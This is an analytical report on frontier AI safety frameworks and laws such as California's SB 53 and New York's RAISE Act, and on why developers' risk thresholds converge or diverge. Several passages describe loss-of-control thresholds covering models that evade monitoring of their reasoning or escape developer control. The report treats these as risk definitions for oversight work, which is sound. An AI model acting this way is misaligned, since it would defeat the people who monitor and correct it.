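SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), requires large developers to write, publish and comply with a "frontier AI framework". The framework must cover ten topics, including how the developer defines and assesses thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. The law applies to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained, or started to train, a model with over 10²⁶ computing operations. Brookings put the number of such companies at roughly five to eight.

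The definition of catastrophic risk gives a level of harm but no probability, requiring only that the risk be "foreseeable and material". One company could set its thresholds to tolerate a 1% yearly chance of an attack that kills more than 50 people, and another could tolerate 0.01%. Both could describe their approach truthfully and comply, even though the first would be accepting a hundred times as much risk.

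Legislators changed the figure to 50 people while revising the bill. An earlier version used 100, according to a committee analysis from the California State Assembly. xAI's framework of August 2025 also uses a figure of 100 deaths.

California's SB 53 defines cyber risk more narrowly than most developers' thresholds do. Its definition covers a cyberattack that a model carries out "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". If a model coached a human hacker through every step of an attack on a power grid, the attack would probably fall outside the definition, however much damage it did. SB 53 also does not list automated AI research as a harm, so such research matters under the law only if it makes one of the listed harms more likely, for example by producing a model that escapes its developer's control.

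The law sets a baseline for catastrophic risk by excluding risk from information that people can already find in similar form from a source "other than a foundation model" (in practice, a general-purpose AI model). The baseline therefore includes textbooks and websites but not a rival's chatbot. A developer can't argue that its model adds no catastrophic risk because a competitor's model gives the same answers, although it could have under the "uniquely enable" test in Meta's 2025 framework. The baseline isn't fixed to a year, which leaves a loophole. If someone posts a chatbot's answer on a public forum, a developer could argue that the information now has an ordinary public source.

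Unusually, SB 53 holds each developer to its own framework. Suppose one company promises to withhold any model that at least doubles novices' chance of making a weapon, and another promises to do so only at a tenfold increase. If each releases a model that triples the chance, only the first has broken its framework and therefore the law. A company with strict, specific thresholds thus takes on more legal risk than one with lax or vague ones.

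Several provisions reduce this incentive to be vague. A developer must publish and justify any material change to its framework within 30 days. By the time it releases a model, it must summarize its risk assessments and their results. It also must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. A weak threshold is still lawful under these rules, but it is easier to see and criticize.

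The penalties are small for companies of this size. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that California caps them at $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company the law covers.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 but complained that it lacked "adequate specificity". Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the amendments she signed on 27 March 2026, which brought the law largely into line with California's. According to Morrison Foerster, the amendments also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Under the amended text published by the New York State Senate, developers can face penalties for failing to comply with their own frameworks.

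New York's requirements could still diverge from California's, because the amended act gives the state's Department of Financial Services broad power to make rules. The department could presumably ask for more detail about thresholds, but it is unclear whether it could require a particular threshold. From 2028, a new office within the department must publish yearly reports that include any changes it recommends to the law.

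### OpenAI's two frameworks

OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* on 28 May 2026. The document serves as the company's official framework in California and as the public summary of its framework in the EU. The table compares it with the Preparedness Framework.

| Danger | Preparedness Framework, Version 2 (15 April 2025) | Frontier Governance Framework (28 May 2026) |
|---|---|---|
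| Cyberattack | High and Critical | Tiers 1 to 3 |
| Biological and chemical weapons | High and Critical | Tiers 1 to 3 |
| Radiological and nuclear weapons | Under study, no tiers | Discussed with biological and chemical weapons, but named in no tier |
| AI self-improvement | High and Critical | Part of loss of control |
| Deception and evading oversight | Under study, no tiers | Exploratory tiers, as part of loss of control |
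| Harmful manipulation | Not a tracked category | Exploratory, no tiers published |

In cyber and biology, OpenAI mostly reused its existing thresholds. Tier 2 has nearly the same wording as High and Tier 3 nearly the same as Critical, while Tier 1 describes models that add little to public resources. The cyber version of Tier 2 refers to uplift for "small organizations", whereas High doesn't specify who benefits.

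In the newer document's examples, OpenAI places a model that gives "step-by-step procedural guidance with specific parameters" in Tier 1 for weapons. To reach Tier 2, and so presumably High, the model's help has to resemble direct contact with an expert and be hard for a non-specialist to find elsewhere. The phrase "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in the older Preparedness Framework could easily have covered step-by-step guidance, so OpenAI's threshold seems to be higher than a reader of Version 2 alone might think.

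OpenAI lowered the level of harm without changing the tiers. Version 2's figures were thousands of victims or hundreds of billions of dollars. The newer document's are more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in a single incident, at least twenty times lower for people and a hundred times lower for money. If the harm figure determined where the tiers began, the tiers should have moved too. Evidently they describe abilities that OpenAI finds worrying for other reasons, and the figure has little effect on them. OpenAI's figure for people is also looser than California's, which counts serious injuries as well as deaths, although OpenAI presents its figure as one example of severe harm.

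The biggest addition is tiers for loss of control. A model reaches Tier 2 if its impact on complex, sustained tasks is broadly equivalent to an expert's and it can reliably evade detection, including by people who monitor its written reasoning. Tier 3 requires it to outperform the most expert humans on most complex projects and to be so stealthy that monitoring can't rule out an escape from control. These tiers combine two dangers, capability and stealth, that the Preparedness Framework separates. On a plain reading, a model that was excellent at AI research but bad at hiding its actions would not reach Tier 2, but it could reach the framework's Critical threshold for self-improvement.

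The EU Code requires measurable tiers for harmful manipulation, and OpenAI has published none, so its document may fall short of the Code. OpenAI argues that monitoring after release works better than testing beforehand for dangers such as influence operations. It may be right, but Measure 4.1 allows other criteria in place of tiers only for risks outside the four it singles out, and harmful manipulation is one of those four. However, the public document is only a summary, and the AI Office is entitled to an unredacted framework, which may include the missing tiers.

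The second problem arose after publication, when OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra and both GPT-6.2 models Critical for cyberattack. Since Tier 3 repeats both conditions for Critical almost word for word, these models appear to have reached the top tier. Measure 4.1 requires at least one tier that the model hasn't reached, so OpenAI would need a Tier 4, unless it has already added one since May. Without a Tier 4, the framework would have no further point at which rising cyber ability would lead to a new decision. Google DeepMind would have the same problem once a model reached the only full cyber threshold in its framework, if it relies on that framework in the EU.

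OpenAI's use of two documents also affects what California can enforce. The law requires a developer to follow the framework it publishes under that law, and OpenAI has named the newer document for that purpose. In that document, OpenAI commits not to deploy a model whose remaining risk is too high, but its stricter commitment to halt development of a Critical model is in the Preparedness Framework. If OpenAI broke the stricter commitment, California might have to argue that the two documents belong together, or that OpenAI had made misleading statements about how it manages risk. OpenAI writes that the documents "together describe" its practices, which would help the state's case.

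Companies have good reason to keep the documents separate, because they can then revise a voluntary policy, or promise more in it than the law requires, with less fear of a penalty if they fall short. But the public may mistake the more ambitious document for the binding one.

### Whether the compliance documents agree more

Anthropic has made the same division. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3.4 (8 July 2026), does not use California's definition of catastrophic risk, and Anthropic addresses SB 53 in its Frontier Compliance Framework of March 2026. Comparing that framework with OpenAI's gives some idea of what the law has changed.

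Anthropic's and OpenAI's compliance documents agree more than their voluntary ones about which harms matter. Anthropic's voluntary policy gives no casualty figure for catastrophic risk and OpenAI's refers to thousands of victims, but both compliance documents refer to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Both also cover cyberattacks, which Anthropic's voluntary policy does not. The harm figures most likely match because of California's law, since both companies use its numbers.

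Developers agree much less about capability levels. OpenAI has three cyber tiers and Anthropic has two, so the same tier number refers to different abilities. Anthropic's Tier 2 covers fully autonomous operations, which makes OpenAI's Tier 3 its nearest counterpart. OpenAI's Tier 2 includes models that only automate familiar kinds of attack. An OpenAI model that has reached Tier 2 may therefore be no more capable or dangerous than an Anthropic model that has not.

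Even the top tiers differ, because OpenAI's Tier 3 repeats the conditions for Critical, which a model can still meet without reaching Anthropic's Tier 2. The legal documents therefore keep the disagreement that made the two companies' cyber verdicts hard to compare in autumn 2026.

The compliance documents also cover less than the voluntary policies. OpenAI's applies to released models, and to internal ones only in some cases involving a model that circumvents oversight. Anthropic's also mainly covers external releases. The voluntary policies therefore still matter more for powerful unreleased models.

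### Thresholds set by a government

The US federal government has begun to set its own threshold, but only for cyberattack. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order of 2 June 2026, gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring models' advanced cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".

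This threshold differs from the developers' own because one official can apply it to every company's models. But crossing it leads only to voluntary steps. A developer may ask the government whether its model qualifies and may give the government access for up to 30 days before offering the model to other trusted partners. The order bars using this section to create a mandatory licence for new models. Because the process is classified, outsiders can't tell whether the NSA's threshold is closer to OpenAI's High threshold or its Critical one. The agencies can share assessments with developers, so companies could align their cyber tiers with the government's without the public knowing.

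The White House does not appear to have announced whether the agencies met their deadline, which fell on 1 August.

A 2025 bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would go further by making developers submit models for federal testing before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. It would apply to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Training compute is easy to measure but a poor substitute for a capability threshold, because better algorithms let developers build equally dangerous models with less of it.

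More recent proposals base their thresholds on harm. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), a House discussion draft from June 2026 uses California's figures of 50 people and $1 billion, and would require licensed auditors to check every six months that companies comply with their own safety plans. The FRONTIER Act, which grew out of that draft, would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict AI development by a company whose actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

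Accounts differ on what the FRONTIER Act's other duties would depend on. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, writes that they would depend on what a system can do, while WLRN describes audits based on a company's revenue and resources. The bill could use both criteria. It would also bring state frontier safety laws under federal control, so the duties to publish thresholds in California and New York might not last in their present form. Its sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, said in September that he hoped for a hearing in November.

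Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing harm above the same two figures through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or an escape from control. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge to order the block. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the proposal "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

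The word "imminent" makes both powers much narrower than a capability threshold. Suppose a model could guide a novice through making a known pathogen, and analysts put the chance of a resulting attack at 2% a year. Anthropic and OpenAI would both place the model above their lower biological thresholds and apply stronger safeguards. However, a court might reasonably find an attack foreseeable but not imminent, and the government would then have no power to stop the release.

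Senator Maria Cantwell's plan of 7 October 2026 comes closest to a common federal scale. MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI* reports that she wants the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, to write risk-based standards for AI capable of catastrophic harm. The standards would cover cyberattack, chemical and biological threats, loss of control and agents that escape their test environments. Independent auditors would verify that developers met the federal safeguards before releasing a model. The plan doesn't specify capability levels, so the agency would have to choose them. For biology, it would first need a practical test that researchers accept and that the best models can't already pass.

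## Shared evidence, coordination or imitation

METR found common elements in the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind in August 2024, before California and New York passed their laws in 2025. Those laws therefore can't be the main reason the early frameworks look alike.

In *The Iron Cage Revisited* (1983), the sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell asked why organizations in the same field grow alike even when this doesn't make them work better. They described three mechanisms, which they said often operate together:

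- **Pressure:** governments, or other organizations they depend on, push them towards a common form. The push can be informal.
- **Copying:** when they are unsure what works, they imitate an organization that seems successful or respectable.
- **Professional norms:** their staff share the same training, belong to the same networks and move between employers.

Safety frameworks may also be similar because developers see the same evidence and reach the same conclusions, or because they coordinate on a common approach. Each explanation leads to different predictions.

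| Explanation | Timing of changes | Wording | Verdicts on similar models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure | After a rule or before a deadline | Alike where the rule is specific | May differ if the rule sets no level of ability |
| Copying | After another company's change, with or without new results | The same phrases, names and even quirks | May differ, because a company can copy words without copying tests |
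| Professional norms | Gradual | The same vocabulary, often from an outside source | Similar where the decision depends on expert judgement |
| Shared evidence | Soon after a result, at several companies | Can differ if the levels match | Similar |
| Coordination | Close together, after talks | Common definitions | Similar if the agreement covers tests |

### Whether the evidence came first

Developers share some evidence. SecureBio has tested the biological abilities of both OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, and the UK's AI Security Institute has run both companies' models through the same simulated cyberattack. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues used models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

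But the closest match between thresholds predates the trial that Hong and colleagues ran in the summer of 2025. Anthropic's CB-1 and OpenAI's High tier in biology both concern people with basic scientific training. OpenAI's Beta framework of December 2023 described such a person, giving an introductory undergraduate biology course as an example of the training. Anthropic adopted a similar description in October 2024. Both companies had therefore decided which people to worry about before anyone had good evidence on how much models helped such people in a laboratory.

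A company should write a threshold before the danger arrives, because it is of little use afterward. The companies may have relied on the same argument rather than the same results. Far more people have an undergraduate science degree than a doctorate in virology, so a model that makes the larger group dangerous could add many more potential attackers.

Later revisions have often followed test results, but mostly from the company's own tests. Anthropic rewrote its upper biological threshold in May 2026 after acknowledging that many models already met the old wording. OpenAI said it was rewriting its whole framework after Astra came close to Critical. Shared evidence should have led other companies to make similar changes at about the same time, but OpenAI does not appear to have revised its upper biological tier when Anthropic did.

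This explanation fits cyberattack less well. By spring 2026 the UK institute had tested OpenAI's and Anthropic's models on the same simulation. OpenAI had a cyber threshold and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had none, and the results changed neither position.

Anthropic had hoped that its thresholds would help developers agree on the risks. In February 2026, it explained that when a model reached an important threshold, the company had planned to use the evidence to persuade other developers and governments to act too. This mostly failed because the thresholds were much more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that the risk was high either. Longer laboratory studies didn't settle the matter, partly because more powerful models were available by the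 time the studies finished. Anthropic took precautions with its own models, but because it was unsure of the risk, others had little reason to do the same.

Shared evidence explains developers' verdicts on their models better than their choice of thresholds. Anthropic and OpenAI both made precautionary determinations in biology between May and August 2025, when their models had similar capabilities and tests left similar doubts. Copying could also have contributed. Once Anthropic had released a model with stronger safeguards, OpenAI could expect criticism if it released a similar model without them.

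### Who could have copied whom

Anthropic wanted other companies to imitate it. It describes its aim as a "race to the top", in which companies have reasons to improve their safeguards instead of weakening them. It says OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months of its own. OpenAI took three months and Google DeepMind eight.

The order of publication fits this account but doesn't prove it, because all three companies could have drawn on METR's idea. The British government had also asked leading developers to publish their safety policies before its AI summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, so OpenAI was under some outside pressure to write one.

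The first company to publish did not necessarily supply the wording. Anthropic's 2023 policy defined its trigger for misuse in general terms, as a substantial increase in the risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's description of a person with basic training came three months later, and Anthropic's similar one came ten months after that, so if either company copied this detail from the other, it was Anthropic.

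Microsoft's tiers look like a clearer case of copying. Its February 2025 framework uses Low, Medium, High and Critical, the same four names as OpenAI's Beta framework. It attaches them to different abilities, as would be expected if Microsoft took the labels and did its own analysis. But both companies may have borrowed the names from security engineers, who had long used them to grade software flaws. Similarly, Anthropic and Google DeepMind both use RAND's security levels.

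All twelve companies in METR's December 2025 survey had signed the Seoul commitments. Three published frameworks before the summit and nine afterwards, seven of them after METR had released its first list of what the three early frameworks had in common. The commitments gave the later companies a reason to write a framework, and they could work from the earlier documents. Meta, Microsoft and G42 included all nine elements that METR tracks.

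The pressure was weak, though. Eight of the twenty signatories were missing from METR's survey ten months after the deadline. The signatories that did publish could still set very different thresholds.

### The spread of clauses about competitors

Within a year, the three largest developers all had clauses that let their duties depend on what rivals do. Anthropic added a broad exception in October 2024, OpenAI included its clause in April 2025, and Google DeepMind had one by September 2025.

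This sequence could result from companies copying one another or from each responding separately to the same problem. Each had promised costly safeguards and could lose customers to a rival that had not. As that became more likely, each had reason to add an exception to its promise.

The wording offers little evidence of copying. The three clauses set quite different conditions, and a company that had borrowed a rival's clause would probably have kept more of its structure.

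The dates alone should barely change anyone's mind. Suppose that such a cluster of clauses had a 60% chance of appearing if the companies were copying one another and a 50% chance if they were responding separately to the same incentive. Someone who began by thinking the two explanations equally likely should then put the chance of copying at

0.6 ÷ (0.6 + 0.5) ≈ 55%

Those percentages are invented, but the clauses could distinguish between the explanations only if one explanation made the cluster much more likely than the other did.

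One company's clause may still have made it easier for others to adopt theirs. The first company to weaken a promise attracts most of the criticism, and later ones can point to its example. Such copying would leave little trace in the wording.

### The split over persuasion

In 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind moved in opposite directions on persuasion. OpenAI's 2023 framework listed persuasion as one of four tracked categories, alongside cyberattack, weapons and autonomy, but version 2 (15 April 2025) dropped it. OpenAI said it would deal with persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning with its products, and investigations of misuse. Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework (September 2025) added a harmful manipulation threshold for models that people could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour systematically in high-stakes settings.

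Google DeepMind probably wasn't copying OpenAI, since it added a danger that OpenAI had just removed. The dates make an agreement between the two on which dangers to cover equally unlikely. Shared evidence could explain the difference only if the companies interpreted it differently, or if important results appeared between April and September. Google DeepMind said its addition built on its own research into manipulation, which suggests private evidence more than shared evidence.

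The two companies may have agreed about how dangerous manipulation is. OpenAI's argument was mostly about which tools to use, since it prefers monitoring after release to testing beforehand, and a company could hold that view and still think manipulation very harmful.

Legal pressure explains part of the later history. Google DeepMind set its threshold for harmful manipulation two months after the EU published its Code of Practice, which covers that risk. OpenAI later brought the subject back in its compliance document, but without tiers. The law seems to have renewed attention to harmful manipulation without producing agreement on a threshold.

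### What the companies have built together

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023. The Forum's February 2026 cyber paper compared members' thresholds but did not set a common one. Members evidently aren't required to have a cyber threshold, since Anthropic's main policy lacks one.

The forum has since started work on a common scale for a related problem. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* describes a draft system for rating how serious a bypass of a model's cyber safeguards is, with comments open until 21 December 2026. The system would help companies compare safeguard failures, but not the capability levels at which they require safeguards.

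Three members of the forum also want a body with a larger role. Google DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis called for a standards body in July 2026, and OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on one, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The body would be modeled on FINRA, through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reported that the talks began before Amodei's essay of 12 September, which called for companies to coordinate on testing and auditing.

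*Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) relays a report that the three companies hoped to launch the body, whose name is tentative, by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight. They had first wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order lacked support within the Trump administration.

*报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026) gives a fuller account of the same report. The authority would support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting incidents, certify auditors and specify how companies should carry out their earlier voluntary commitments. The working group had not decided whether the authority should run tests itself or how it would divide the work with the US government's testing centre.

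It would also set benchmarks to decide which models need assessment. These would be a shared capability threshold for testing, but not for safeguards. Two companies could send their models to the same assessors at the same point and still disagree about which results require stronger safeguards.

Several of the explanations apply to the plan. According to 李, the White House told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government became more involved, so they were coordinating partly under pressure. The working group's possible science advisers included Beth Barnes, who founded METR, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board and advises the government's testing centre. The group had not formally approached everyone on its list, but the names show how small the profession is and how easily a few people's ideas could reach several companies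 without any agreement between the companies.

FINRA is an imperfect model for such a body. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal regulator, supervises FINRA, and most firms that sell securities to the public have to join it. The planned authority would at first have neither federal supervision nor mandatory membership. Stan notes that nobody has set out its enforcement powers.

### OpenAI's proposal for shared limits

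On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed going further than common tests. He called for limits that developers would commit not to cross until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a concrete milestone. *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development* (Do Rosario, 2026) reports that he gave neither an initial limit nor a starting date.

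On 30 November, OpenAI turned the idea into two principles. One is that there should be limits on how much smarter than people AI can become, and that developers could raise these limits as safety methods and human abilities improve. The other is that developers should have to show that their safeguards are sufficient before crossing each of a series of capability thresholds. OpenAI thinks the test for the first threshold should focus on monitorability, or how well people can follow what a model is doing, because more capable models have become harder to monitor.

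These thresholds would differ from those in today's frameworks because OpenAI would base them largely on perplexity, which reflects general ability. Companies could therefore all respect the same limit while keeping different thresholds for biology and cyberattack. The shared limit would also cover dangers that nobody has yet thought to list.

OpenAI presents this as a proposal rather than an agreement. In a post quoted in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), its chief executive, Sam Altman, called it "a high-level idea" and said the details would matter a lot. Republic World's *'I Love Technology but I Love People More'* reports that Amodei called on the same day for legislation on risk assessments, independent testing and oversight. The two positions are compatible, but Amodei was not endorsing OpenAI's limits.

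| Initiative | Position in early December 2026 | Would it make thresholds match? |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | Operating since 2023; draft rating scale open for comment | Not so far; it has compared members' thresholds |
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI | Planned; no launch apparent | Perhaps for deciding which models need assessment |
| OpenAI's shared limits | Proposed; no figure, date or agreement | For general ability only |
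| White House accord | Six companies have signed; first deadlines ahead | No capability threshold among the reported milestones |

The best evidence that no common standard was operating by the end of November is OpenAI's statement that it makes important safety decisions "without knowing whether other labs are operating according to comparable standards". CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the accord's signatories agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal controls in place by 31 January 2027.

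### The antitrust problem

American antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors, and a promise to build less capable products could look like one. *AI Pacing Agreements*, an article by the law firm Holland & Knight, warns that courts could treat a joint slowdown as an agreement to restrict output or slow innovation, and that existing legal exemptions offer only partial protection.

*Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini filed a proposed class action on 18 September. The plaintiffs argue that the companies agreed to slow down when their leaders publicly supported Amodei's essay, and that a slowdown makes subscriptions worth less. They don't object to a company slowing down by itself. Public statements of support are weak evidence of an agreement, but the plaintiffs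 also cite a July statement in which senior employees at several laboratories acknowledged the competitive pressure not to slow down alone.

AI companies have asked Congress and regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown, according to *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026). Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, as saying that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging". Jonathan Kanter, former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, argued that genuine cooperation on safety needs no exemption because the law doesn't prohibit it.

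Both views can be right, because the risk depends on what the companies agree to. In 2014, federal agencies said that sharing technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to cause antitrust problems. By analogy, companies could probably share test methods or warnings about dangerous abilities with little antitrust risk. Mondaq notes that the 2014 statement doesn't settle questions about the pace of development or the timing of releases. An agreement on where High begins is riskier if it determines when companies may release products. Of these arrangements, OpenAI's proposal that developers commit not to cross a common limit is the closest to what the plaintiffs describe.

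The law also makes copying and coordination harder to tell apart. A company that wants its rivals to adopt a threshold can publish it, explain it and hope they follow. Anthropic's "race to the top" relied on this kind of open example. If each rival then independently adopts something similar, that is generally lawful, whereas a private agreement to do the same might not be. Both copying and private agreement can produce identical documents.

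### Who would write the rules

Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. According to The Straits Times, he accepts that AI needs guardrails but disputes who writes them and whose interests they protect. *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, in The American Conservative, similarly argues that only established, wealthy companies could afford the burden.

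Fixed costs partly support the objection. If an assessment cost $20 million, it would take 0.1% of the revenue of a company that earned $20 billion a year, but 20% of the revenue of one that earned $100 million. A threshold based on ability would exempt small companies whose models are far behind the leaders', but not the newcomers that are catching up, which the leaders have most reason to fear.

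The choice of test could also favour the founders. A body run by companies that keep their weights private might require safeguards, such as monitoring users, that a developer of open-weight models can't provide. That requirement could have a sound safety reason, since nobody can recall a downloaded model, but it would also remove a competitor, and outsiders would struggle to tell which was the real reason for it.

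According to 李, the working group did not expect the first round of assessments to include Meta or many open-model developers, though the standards could later cover them if their models became capable enough. They would avoid the early costs but might later be bound by rules they had no part in writing. The founders could reduce this problem by giving smaller developers and independent experts a vote on the thresholds before they apply to those developers.

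The critics have interests of their own. Cohere's framework had the fewest of METR's nine elements, so a common standard would probably require more change from Cohere than from Anthropic or OpenAI. Gomez could still be right about who should write the standard.

### How far the explanations can be separated

No single explanation fits the whole record. The evidence for pressure is clearest where a rule sets a specific number or deadline, as California's law did with the harm figures that Anthropic and OpenAI use in their compliance documents. It is nearly as clear for the many frameworks that followed Seoul, although the companies also had earlier documents to copy.

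Legal pressure and copying are hard to separate because current rules partly reflect earlier voluntary frameworks. Anthropic says the principles behind those frameworks helped inform early AI rules, including those in California, New York and the EU. A company that adds an element to its framework to comply with the law may therefore be indirectly copying a choice that Anthropic or OpenAI made in 2023.

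The dates are evidence against laboratory results as the cause of the common focus on novices in biology, but they don't show whether developers copied one another or drew on an argument shared among a small group of experts. A common commercial incentive explains the clauses about competitors just as well as copying does. Formal coordination explains the least so far. The Frontier Model Forum had been running for more than two years when its paper recorded members' incompatible cyber thresholds, and the more ambitious coordination plans are too recent to have shaped the versions of the frameworks in force.

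Private coordination is harder to rule out. If members of the forum exchanged confidential lists of worrying abilities, as Anthropic planned to do with its own list in 2025, they may have coordinated their working thresholds without changing their published ones.

Drafts, meeting notes and interviews with the people who wrote the thresholds would be much better evidence of the thresholds' origins than publication dates are. A rival's wording in the margin of a draft would suggest copying, and a memo about a test result would suggest that the developer relied on evidence. The antitrust suit might uncover some of this material. If a judge lets it proceed, the plaintiffs could demand the companies' messages about one another, though probably only those concerning the alleged slowdown.
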